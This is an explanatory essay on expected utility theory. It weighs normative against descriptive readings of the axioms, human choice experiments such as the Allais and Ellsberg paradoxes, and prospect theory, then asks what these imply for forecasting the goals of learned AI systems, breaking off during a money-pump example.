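# Utility functions as ideals or as descriptions of AI agents, and what this means for forecasting their goals

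## What a utility function says about an agent, and Kreps's two uses for it

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use such functions to model how people choose between jobs, insurance policies or investments. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard model since the 1940s has been expected utility, in which the agent takes the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. People who forecast the goals of advanced AI systems have borrowed this model. They often assume that a capable system will behave as if it maximised some utility function, and then work out what a maximiser of that function would do.

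"This agent maximises a utility function" can mean two things. On the *descriptive reading*, the utility model is a claim about how the agent chooses, and the model is wrong if the agent's choices don't fit it. On the *normative reading*, the model is a standard for choosing well, so an agent whose choices don't fit falls short of that standard. Economists have used both readings for decades, and David Kreps's well-known textbook *Notes on the theory of choice* (1988) has separate headings for them. Forecasts about AI seldom state which reading they rely on.

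### Preferences over lotteries

The theory starts with comparisons between options and introduces numbers later. X ≽ Y means that an agent likes option X at least as much as option Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y. All these comparisons together make up the agent's preference relation.

Even this is an idealisation. *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) describes two complaints about it from economists. One school objects that nobody observes choices between arbitrary pairs of options, only what shoppers buy given their incomes and the prices they face. Another objects that people choose partly at random, so a fixed ranking loses information that real choices contain.

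A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A sure outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has a probability of one. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries, but only the final probabilities matter in the theory. For example, if one fair coin toss leads to either C or a second fair toss between A and B, the lottery is the same as 25% A, 25% B and 50% C.

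John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, built their theory of utility on conditions that such preferences might satisfy. Modern textbooks state four of these conditions, which this report calls "the axioms". *Completeness* requires that for any two lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent may be indifferent between them, but it must be able to compare them. *Transitivity* requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

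*Continuity* concerns trade-offs between chances. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there must be some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Someone who would accept no risk of death whatever, however tiny, for the sake of a better lunch violates continuity. (Most people do cross the road for a better lunch.)

*Independence* is the axiom that has caused the most trouble. It requires that L ≽ M if and only if

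pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N

for every lottery N and every p above 0 and up to 1. In words: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and a host tosses a coin. On tails you get a biscuit whatever you asked for, and on heads you get your drink. You should still ask for tea. The biscuit cannot spoil the tea, because you never get both.

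### What the theorem establishes

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ under L and qᵢ its probability under M. A function of this kind is a *utility representation* of the preferences. An agent that satisfies the axioms, so that one utility function fits all its preferences, is *coherent*.

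The proof also gives a way to measure u. Completeness and transitivity let us rank a finite set of outcomes from worst to best, and we assign the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, there is a probability p for each outcome in between at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We define the outcome's utility as p. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing the agent's ranking of lotteries. Each lottery then reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability.

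The numbers are unique only up to a positive affine transformation. If u represents the preferences through its expected values, the other functions that do so are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the ratio of one temperature gap to another is the same on both. So it is meaningless to call an outcome with utility 0.8 "twice as good" as one with utility 0.4, and the theorem provides no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. When there is no uncertainty, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, because, as Gilboa and colleagues note, any increasing transformation then serves equally well.

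The result is an equivalence between two descriptions of the same pattern of preference, one in terms of axioms and one in terms of a formula. It does not describe what goes on inside the agent. A coherent agent behaves *as if* it multiplied utilities by probabilities and added them up. It might do that calculation, follow habits that happen to have the same result, or consult an oracle.

A good fit also doesn't establish what the agent believes or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises this point about a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The derived functions may not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and a different formula might fit the same preferences and be closer to the agent's psychology. *Notes to Decision Theory* still leans towards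 the view that the expected-utility representation best explains such preferences, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

Gilboa and colleagues retell an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann that shows how inferring beliefs from choices can go wrong. A man satisfies all of Savage's axioms, but money is worth less to him if his wife dies. If he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, and a dollar would be worth a third as much to him if she did, he will bet as if her chance of dying were 25%. His choices are coherent, but an observer who infers his beliefs from his bets will get them wrong.

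### One choice, two verdicts

Take an agent that ranks outcome A over B and B over C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The indifference then fixes the remaining number:

u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Suppose the agent now has to choose between B and a worse gamble, one with even odds of A and C. B has a utility of 0.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent should take B, in whichever sense of "should" one has in mind.

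Suppose the agent takes the 50% gamble over B. Then no utility function fits all its preferences. It is indifferent between B and the 60% gamble, so by transitivity it prefers a 50% chance of A to a 60% chance of A. But the two gambles differ only in a tenth of the probability, which goes to A in the 60% gamble and to C in the 50% gamble. Since the agent prefers A to C, independence requires it to prefer the 60% gamble. Resolving the contradiction means giving up one of the agent's judgments or one of the axioms.

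On the descriptive reading, the model has failed, because it predicted B and the agent took the gamble. The agent is not at fault, and it is up to the modeller to fix the model. The first measurement may have been off, so that u(B) was never 0.6. The agent may choose with some randomness, in which case the model needs an error term. Or expected utility may be the wrong formula for this agent, and another formula would predict its choices better.

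On the normative reading, the agent has made a mistake, and this doesn't count against the model. An agent that accepts the axioms now has a reason to change something, but the axioms don't determine what. It could decide that it should have taken B. It could also decide that B was only ever worth about a 45% chance of A, not 60%, and that it was right to take the gamble.

The difference matters when predicting the agent's next choice. If a descriptive model has just made a wrong prediction, we should trust its next one less. A standard isn't undermined when the agent chooses differently, because it never predicted the choice. The fact that an agent ought to take B is no evidence that it will, unless something makes the agent do as it ought.

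Another way out is to describe the outcomes differently. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest likes apples but always takes the second largest in the bowl so as not to look greedy. A ranking can fit this guest's choices only if it covers both the apple and the impression that taking it makes. Similarly, our agent might enjoy the thrill of a gamble, so that "A after a gamble" is a better outcome than A alone. Redescribing outcomes this way is legitimate and often right, but it creates two problems. Data on which apples people take rarely include data on embarrassment, and a modeller who may redescribe outcomes after every surprise can fit any behaviour, which makes the model useless for forecasting.

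### Kreps's two uses

Kreps's book grew out of a course he taught at Stanford's business school. Its central character is Totrep, short for "trade-off talking rational economic person", an ideal chooser who satisfies the standard axioms. The introduction discusses normative and descriptive applications under separate headings, and the division recurs throughout the book. For instance, the chapter on utility functions for money separates the normative uses of measures of risk aversion from the descriptive ones. Chapter 12 covers normative uses of the models on parts of a larger problem. Chapter 14, the last, covers the experimental evidence. It discusses the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, which are two patterns of choice that the standard models cannot accommodate, and framing effects, where the wording of a question changes the answer. Kreps concludes that people are poor intuitive statisticians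 whose rules of thumb bias their choices in ways the standard models miss.

The axioms have to meet a different standard for each use. For the normative use, a decision maker has to accept them on reflection. A person facing a hard decision considers the axioms, finds them sensible, and answers some easy questions, such as whether they would prefer B or a 60% chance of A. Because they accept the axioms, they can use the utility function derived from those answers to make the hard decision. Past violations of the axioms don't count against this use, and may be why the person wants help.

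The descriptive use requires only that people's choices obey the axioms closely enough in the situations the economist wants to explain. People need not accept the axioms or even have heard of them. How close is close enough depends on the purpose. For example, a model that gets many individuals slightly wrong may still predict the total demand for insurance.

Neither use requires the axioms to hold for each part of an agent's life taken separately, and the subject of chapter 12 shows why. A decision model covers only part of a life, with result x, and leaves out the rest, with result y. This is harmless if y is statistically independent of x and the agent cannot alter y. Then we can define v(x) as the average of u(x, y) over the possible values of y, and the agent's preferences over gambles on x satisfy the axioms, with v as the utility function. Kreps works through three variations on the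 basic problem: x and y may be statistically dependent, the agent may have some discretion over y, and the uncertainty may resolve at different times.

Suppose a traveller can win a skiing trip or a beach trip and likes them equally, provided the right clothes are in the suitcase. With the wrong clothes, either trip is worth nothing. A trip known in advance is worth 1, because the traveller can pack for it. If a coin toss decides the trip after the suitcase is closed, whatever the traveller packed is right half the time, so the toss-up is worth 0.5. Independence, applied to trips alone, requires someone who likes the two trips equally to like the toss-up just as much. The traveller likes it less because the toss comes too late to pack for the result, but is still fully coherent over complete outcomes, which include both the trip and what is in the suitcase.

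An economist who records only the trips will report a violation of the axioms. An adviser who applies the axioms to the trips will wrongly tell the traveller to stop minding the coin toss. Anyone who tests a person or an AI system on only part of its choices risks making the same mistakes.

### What the axioms contribute to each use

Gilboa and colleagues argue that the reason for having both the axioms and the equivalent formula depends on the use. In normative work, the axioms are useful for persuading people. Many people who are told to maximise a function, particularly where feelings or moral values are at stake, will think the adviser has done too much mathematics and understood too little about human beings. But most will agree that their preferences should be complete and transitive. The theorem then shows them that a maximised function describes the behaviour they have agreed to.

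The paper acknowledges that the value of the axioms is much less obvious in descriptive work. If an economist finds that the choices of 78% of the people in a data set are consistent with utility maximisation, then the choices of the same 78% must be consistent with the equivalent axioms. Proving the equivalence therefore doesn't make the theory more accurate, though axioms can help a researcher design tests and find the weak part of a theory.

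Gilboa and colleagues argue that axioms can supply reasons for taking a model seriously when data cannot decide. This happens when the theories are too new to have been tested, when every available theory fails somewhere, or when nobody can run the test that matters. Expected utility won its place in this way. Between 1948 and 1951 Savage used the axioms, in letters and conversation, to persuade leading economists, including Paul Samuelson, that it should be the benchmark model of choice under risk. Nobody could then foresee how well it would explain economic behaviour or how badly it would do in experiments, and it did not turn out to be generally correct. The psychologist Amos Tversky liked to say that he could devise an experiment to refute any axiom people named.

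A forecaster of future AI systems, much like Savage's correspondents, has to choose a framework with little data on the systems in question, so axioms naturally carry a lot of weight in that debate. But the axioms are appealing as a description partly because of our experience with people. An economist can defend utility maximisation by saying that people mostly choose transitively when the decision is important, and listeners will check this against everyone they know. They have no comparable experience with AI systems that do not yet exist.

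The normative use also has difficulties. Gilboa and colleagues count a way of behaving as rational for a person if that person does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. By this test, a person can violate the axioms and still be rational. For example, someone may understand Savage's axioms and still decline to follow them in decisions about global warming, because the axioms require a precise starting probability and any particular number seems arbitrary. Likewise, if our agent studies the A, B and C example and sticks to all its choices, we have no grounds for calling it irrational by this test.

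Of the four, completeness looks the hardest to defend as a norm. *Marginal Utility Matters*, the *Introduction* to a more recent book on economic choice, contends that a well-informed agent facing clear alternatives may have no preference between them without being indifferent. A small rise in one salary should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but it may not help someone who can't compare them. People who can't compare their options still have to choose, and they may sensibly stay with what they have. Economists who treat every choice as the sign of a preference will then find violations of the classical axioms, even in people whose decision rules never lead them to a dominated outcome, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative. On this view, the axioms need amending, because an agent can violate them without being at fault.

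### Advice for real choosers

Besides serving as an ideal or a description, a utility function can help someone make a decision. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky call this the prescriptive use in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, a chapter from the same year as Kreps's textbook. (Other writers treat "prescriptive" and "normative" as synonyms.) They assign each use its own test. A descriptive model has to match observed choices, a normative model has to be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model has to help people make better decisions. An argument that a model fails one test may therefore not show that it fails another.

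Transitivity, for example, is an axiom in most normative theories, but it is often false as a description. People's preferences can form cycles, perhaps because they attend to different features in each comparison. An adviser can use transitivity to help a client, Mr Johnson, who cannot choose between A and C because they differ in too many ways at once. The adviser invents an option B such that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C. If Johnson thinks his preferences ought to be transitive, he now has a reason to choose A. But a careful adviser also tries the reverse, looking for an option D such that Johnson prefers C to D and D to A. If there is one, the first result came from the adviser's ingenuity and is little evidence of Johnson's preferences.

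Independence can do similar work. Bell and colleagues use a study in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of those who saw the figures as survival rates, 37% preferred treatment B; of those who saw the same figures as death rates, 61% did. Now a Ms Jones wants help with this choice. Out of every 100 patients, the treatments have these results:

| Result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
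|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dies later in the first year | 20 | 21 |
| Dies between years one and five | 32 | 53 |
| Lives at least five years | 38 | 26 |

The adviser asks her to picture an urn with 100 balls, each labeled with one result for treatment A and one for treatment B. The balls can be labeled so that 78 have the same result for both treatments. By the independence axiom, those 78 cannot affect the choice, so they are removed. On the remaining 22, A gives 10 deaths during treatment and 12 long survivals, while B gives one death in the first year and 21 deaths between years one and five.

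The adviser then makes A slightly worse, so that it offers an even chance of death in treatment or long survival, and B slightly better, so that the patient is certain to live between one and five years. She prefers the worsened A to the improved B, so she should choose A in the original problem.

Ms Jones may not be satisfied, because she cares about regret and the labels on the balls leave it out. She asks whether, if she picks A, she will find out what would have happened under B. Bell and colleagues regard her concern as something an adviser has to wrestle with, not a mistake.

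They call it a "Platonic myth" that a utility function exists deep down in the client and that the analyst only has to uncover it. In their view, the analyst and client build the function together, one simple comparison at a time, and the client forces each answer into line with the others. So ending up with a utility function is poor evidence that the client had one at the start. They also concede that there is little proof that the method works. Nobody had taken a hundred decision makers, trained half of them in it and compared how their lives went.

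The same chapter explains how a normative model comes to be used as a description. Economists commonly assume that everyone in a market maximises expected utility, though they know most people are not coherent enough to do so. They defend the assumption by arguing that large departures from the model would not last, because a few people would exploit them for profit, the others would learn, and the economy would settle near the state the model predicts. The model's merit as an ideal therefore supports its use as a description. This may well be right for some markets, but it depends entirely on whether people do exploit mistakes and learn from them. The defence fails where nobody can exploit a mistake, or where whoever makes it does not learn from it.

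### Learned systems

The goals of some machines are easy to identify because they are written in the code. Programmers give a traditional chess program a scoring rule that assigns points to each piece, such as a queen or a pawn, and the program searches for moves that lead to high scores. Anyone can learn what the program is trying to achieve by reading that rule.

A *learned system* is an AI whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from a goal written into its program. Today's language models are learned systems. Their developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions, run it on an example, measure how far its output falls short, and change the numbers so that the output would have been slightly better. They repeat this an enormous number of times, first training the network to predict the next piece of a text, then rewarding answers that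 human or automatic graders approve of.

The developers do write the measure of error and the rule for handing out rewards, but these belong to the training process. Training produces numerical parameters that scored well on the training cases. Good scores there are compatible with many different goals, or with a set of habits that don't add up to any goal. Some learned systems, such as game-playing programs, contain a part that estimates future reward, but that part is also a product of training and may be wrong about situations that training never covered.

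So a learned system has no explicitly written utility function to consult. When someone attributes one to it, either a researcher has fitted the function to the system's behaviour, or a theorist has argued that the system will come to have one. The fitted function is a descriptive claim that can be tested against the system's further choices. The theorist's argument usually starts from the normative appeal of the axioms, and then needs some reason why training or use would push the system towards them, much as economists need their argument about markets. A language model's agreement with the axioms doesn't supply that reason, because a model can defend transitivity fluently on request without making transitive choices. Finding out whether its choices are transitive takes an experiment.

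## Human choice experiments and what economists concluded from them

Many people make choices that break the independence axiom, and the most famous example began as an argument about how a rational person should choose. In May 1952, supporters of expected utility, mostly Americans and led by Samuelson and Savage, met a small group of French critics at a conference on risk in Paris. The leading critic, the economist Maurice Allais, devised a pair of choices in which he thought a prudent person would depart from the theory. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues from the conference records and Allais's writings that Allais was concerned with the "rational man", not the "real man". The example did not become a standard test of how real people choose until the 1970s.

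### The Allais paradox

Allais stated the prizes in francs. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, gives the familiar version in dollars. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
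| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People first choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many take A, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They then take D, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same, and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B has

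u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the reverse of what the choice of A implied, however much or little the person values money.

The table also shows why economists usually blame independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we cover up that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Mongin cautions that the argument also assumes people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. We can't tell from the choices alone which assumption failed.

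In 1952, Allais polled 101 respondents he had selected, and 27 years later he reported that 46% of them had violated expected utility. Five better-designed studies between 1968 and 1979, with 19 to 72 participants each, found violation rates from 27% to 61%. The highest rate came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had adjusted the prizes to bring out the effect. Mongin notes that the rates in the other studies did not exceed 42%.

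In most of these studies, the majority made a pair of choices that expected utility allows. This is weaker support than it sounds, since a person who tossed a coin for each answer would do so half the time. The direction of the violations is more informative. Starmer points out that no theory of behaviour will be right every time, and that the most we can ask is for its errors to fall equally on both sides. In these studies they don't, because A with D is much more common than B with C, although both pairs violate the theory equally.

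Allais found a second pattern, now called the common ratio effect, in which people violate expected utility theory even more often. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, which can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

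### Ellsberg's urn

Allais told people the probabilities. Savage's version of the theory also covers choices where the probabilities aren't given, and requires the agent to choose as if it had assigned its own. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a case where many people violate this requirement.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

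People commonly answer "red" and then "black or yellow". Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for the three colours. The first answer implies r > b. The second implies b + y > r + y, and subtracting y gives b > r. No probabilities can satisfy both inequalities. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow, and economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg asked people about the bets informally rather than in a controlled experiment, so he had no violation rate to compare with Allais's.

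The axiom at issue is the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence. If two options pay the same in some event, here the drawing of a yellow ball, then what they pay in that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, report that Ellsberg was "considerably surprised" to find that he was questioning this axiom. They use the episode to show that axioms are useful in descriptive work because axioms identify which general property of a theory a counterexample puts in doubt.

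### One choice in two wordings

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

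The two groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die. Yet 72% of the first group took the certain option, but only 22% of the second did. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, notes that students, university staff and practising physicians all responded similarly.

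Framing effects are a bigger problem for the descriptive reading than Allais's choices are. A different formula for combining outcomes and probabilities might explain why people choose A and D. But no formula that uses only outcomes and probabilities can give different answers to the two versions of the disease problem, because the outcomes and probabilities are the same in both.

### Keeping the axioms as advice

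Kahneman and Tversky thought the axioms were still good advice that people often fail to follow, a view that is compatible with Kreps's separation of the two uses. *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics* (Starmer and Sugden, 2025) quotes Kahneman's recollection that the pair kept utility theory "as a logic of rational choice" but gave up the idea that people are perfectly rational. Tversky used the phrase "lawyers for the misguided" for theorists who tried to justify Allais's pattern.

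Savage's own experience is the best support for this response. When he first saw Allais's problem, he too chose A and D. He then rearranged it into a table like the one above, decided that he preferred C to D, and concluded that his first answer had been a mistake. He wanted the axioms so that he could check and correct his own decisions, and he used them here to revise one.

It is less clear that other people would do the same. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. According to Starmer and Sugden, Kahneman and Tversky withdrew this claim in 1992, and may have included it only to satisfy a critical referee. Allais never accepted that there was anything to correct. Following hints in Allais, Mongin suggests that experimenters should collect people's reasons along with their choices, pick out those who reason well, and see which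 rule these people endorse. A few of Allais's followers tried this in the 1970s. Careful reasoners who stuck to A and D after studying the table would pass Gilboa and colleagues' test of rationality.

### Prospect theory and other rivals

If expected utility describes people badly, researchers can look for a formula that does better. By 2000, Starmer counted well over ten. The best known is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It values an option at

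w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + …,

where v measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and w turns each probability into a *decision weight*. The function v flattens out in both directions, so a second $100 gained adds less than the first and a second $100 lost hurts less than the first. Losses also count for more than equal gains.

The decision weights explain Allais. Set v(0) = 0. A person prefers A to B if v(1) > w(0.10)v(5) + w(0.89)v(1), which rearranges to

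[1 − w(0.89)] v(1) > w(0.10)v(5).

The same person prefers D to C if

w(0.10)v(5) > w(0.11)v(1).

Both can hold as long as w(0.11) + w(0.89) is less than 1. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that the weights on an event and its opposite add up to less than the weight on a certainty, a property they called subcertainty. For example, suppose the weights on 0.10, 0.11 and 0.89 are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.75, and that v(1) = 1 and v(5) = 1.5. Then A scores 1 and B scores 0.96, while D scores 0.21 and C scores 0.15.

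The reference point explains the disease problem. People who read how many will be "saved" think of gains, where the flattening of v favours the safe option, while people who read how many will "die" think of losses, where it favours the gamble.

A separate model for Ellsberg's urn assumes that a person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bet by the worst one. The proportion of black balls could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so a bet on black could have no chance of winning, while a bet on red has a one-third chance. In the second pair, "red or yellow" has a worst case of one-third, while "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance whatever the mix. The model therefore predicts that people will choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, as they usually do.

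Prospect theory's probability weights can make a worse option score higher than a better one. Suppose a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.14 and a 20% chance gets 0.22. Then a 10% chance of $100 plus a separate 10% chance of $99 can score higher than a 20% chance of $100, which is plainly better. Kahneman and Tversky added a preliminary step in which people discard an option if they can see that another is better in this way. The economist John Quiggin objected that the revised theory allowed preferences to form cycles, which he called an "undesirable result". Starmer replies that the objection has no basis in evidence. Starmer ran an experiment to look for the cycles that prospect theory implies, and clearly found them. Economists had criticised the theory for a correct prediction because they thought the predicted behaviour was irrational.

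The 1979 version of prospect theory covers only simple gambles with at most two prizes other than zero, and Kahneman himself later called it "a pretty good theory in a very limited domain".

### Doubting that the axioms are good norms

Others think the people in these experiments may have done nothing wrong. Allais held this view about violations of independence. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, also questions whether rationality requires completeness and transitivity. He starts from the philosopher David Hume's position that reason serves our desires and cannot find fault with them unless they rest on a false belief.

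Suppose Jane can't say whether she prefers £10 or a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning thousands of pounds. She picks whichever option the wording makes stand out, and freely admits that a different wording would have led her to pick the other. Her desires don't settle which option she prefers, and she has made no error of fact or logic.

Jane's case makes framing effects look less foolish, but I doubt it excuses the disease result, and Starmer finds it hard to deny that the two sets of answers are unsound together. Either answer may be reasonable on its own when a person's reasons don't settle the choice. But someone who saw both versions side by side and still wanted different programmes would need a reason other than the wording.

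Sugden uses regret to argue against transitivity. In his example, Cathy chooses f over g, g over h, and h over f. If she cares partly about how she will feel about the option she turned down, then having f after rejecting g is a different experience from having f after rejecting h, and her cycle needn't contain any mistake. Dold, introducing a journal issue on the work of the economist Mario Rizzo, describes a related policy dispute in which critics object to treating departures from the standard axioms as errors for governments to fix, since this risks imposing outsiders' values on the people concerned.

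Sugden and Tversky disagree about whether the people in the experiments were at fault. The answer doesn't affect how well the model describes people, since it mispredicted their choices either way. If anything, there is less reason to expect people to satisfy the axioms if Sugden is right, because they would have no mistake to correct.

### Rescuing the model by redescribing outcomes

Cathy's case suggests a way to save expected utility. Perhaps "nothing" under option B is really "nothing, after turning down a certain million", which is worse than the plain "nothing" under D. Let r be the utility of this worse outcome, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 as before, and assume u(5) = 1.5. Then D beats C by 0.15 to 0.11, and A beats B if 1 > 0.15 + 0.89 + 0.01r, which requires r to be below −4. The contradiction therefore disappears if the loss in utility from ordinary nothing to regretful nothing is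 more than four times the gain from nothing to a million dollars.

Steele (2014), in *Choice Models*, observes that critics call expected utility theory both false and unfalsifiable, and traces this to different views on how freely we may describe outcomes. If outcomes are sums of money, the theory is often false. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A receiver who cared only about money would accept $2, so the proposer should offer no more, yet people overwhelmingly settle on an even split. The model fits again if we assign lower utility to unfair deals. With no limit on such changes, we could even count "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, and people's choices in the disease problem would no longer conflict with the theory.

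A redescription is useful only if it applies beyond the choice it was made to fit. A researcher who says that r is below −4 should be willing to use the same number to predict other choices in which someone turns down a guaranteed million. If each new choice needs a new number, the model only describes choices people have already made.

Sugden also objects that Savage's theorem assumes we can attach any outcome to any event and ask the agent to choose between the resulting options. The theorem derives an outcome's utility from these choices. But we can't put "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" into a choice where nobody offered a guaranteed million. Redescribing outcomes to mention the rejected options therefore removes the violation, but the theorem no longer proves that a utility function exists.

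### The "as if" defence

In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage answered the complaint that people don't think in expected utilities by arguing that the theory claims only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". On this view, the theory should be judged only by whether it predicts the relevant class of decisions accurately enough.

This standard is reasonable, and it means that a laboratory question about imaginary millions doesn't by itself refute a model of the insurance market. But it is also demanding, because defending the model then requires a record of accurate predictions in that market. Friedman and Savage had little direct evidence of this kind. They showed that a utility curve with both risk-averse and risk-loving stretches could fit five broad facts about behaviour, including that the same people buy insurance and gamble. This was a start,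 but it didn't count as a successful prediction because they had chosen the shape of the curve to fit those facts.

Dekel and Lipman discuss how much a useful model may get wrong. Suppose we explain why a man insures his house by saying that he maximises expected utility, cares only about money and always dislikes risk. We want to predict whether he will also insure his car and his boat. We then learn that he sometimes plays poker with friends, which contradicts the model. Dekel and Lipman wouldn't worry about this, because we built the model to predict insurance choices, and we could easily add his enjoyment of an evening with friends without changing our explanation of why he insures his house.

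They would also keep the model if his other choices violated expected utility, as long as it still predicted his insurance choices well, though they would trust it less in new situations. If Allais-type choices began to make the insurance predictions less accurate, they would change the formula and could still keep the idea that he dislikes risk. They would give up the model if it needed many different adjustments, because it would then predict only cases very close to those it was built on.

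These economists disagree with a strict "as if" view on one point. They think a plausible account of why people choose as they do is a reason, beyond the data, to trust a model. They would sometimes prefer an intuitive model to one that fits the existing data slightly better. That seems right to me when the intuition comes from long experience of the people being modeled, but much less so when it comes from finding the axioms attractive.

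### Whether an appealing axiom predicts behaviour

In a second paper, in 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that the reader would not deliberately violate any of the axioms, and that this is some reason to think people avoid flagrant violations. Starmer objects that the first claim is about what people approve of and the second is about what they do. Inferring the second from the first requires a *bridge premise*, such as "people rarely act against principles they accept".

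Starmer finds little support for the premise that people obey the axioms they find appealing. Introspection can't support it, since a person who has just endorsed independence will naturally imagine following it in the next example too. A psychological theory in which principles govern choices might support it, but the "as if" defence was meant to avoid relying on any such theory, and most models of how people decide give reasons to expect departures from the axioms. The experiments count against the premise directly. Savage built his theory around a version of independence but violated it when given Allais's problem. Nearly everyone agrees that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer, yet rewording does change people's answers. An axiom's appeal is therefore weak evidence that any particular person obeys it.

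The best support comes from markets. People usually demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which standard theory doesn't predict. The gap tends to shrink when they trade repeatedly in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. One explanation is that people start out cautious, miss trades they would have liked, and adjust. This evidence covers only one anomaly in one kind of market, and people who answer Allais's question once get no such practice.

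## Arguments that capable AI systems will come to satisfy the axioms

Repeated auctions seem to rid traders of one anomaly, perhaps because it makes them miss good deals. Some AI researchers expect something similar to happen to machines, and to go much further. They think that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off, and that a capable enough system will stop doing it. This argument starts from a reason why an agent *ought* to be coherent and ends with a forecast that advanced systems *will* be. Every version of it therefore needs a further premise about how the disadvantages of incoherence lead to coherent behaviour.

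### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain, although the agent wants to make each trade when it is offered. There is a simple one for cyclic preferences in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015. A man would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, rather be in San Jose than San Francisco, and rather be in Berkeley than San Jose. Each time, he will pay $50 for a taxi to the place he prefers. Suppose he starts in Berkeley with $1,000:

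| Taxi ride | Where he is afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Berkeley | $1,000 |
| First | San Francisco | $950 |
| Second | San Jose | $900 |
| Third | Berkeley | $850 |

He is back where he began with $150 less, and is willing to make the same trips again. Staying at home would have been better, so taking the taxis was a dominated strategy.

Arbital describes another money pump for people who violate independence. Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Someone will roll two ten-sided dice, one after the other, to get a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, you win $1 million on 90 to 99. If it is set to B, you win $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and you pay a penny to move it to B.

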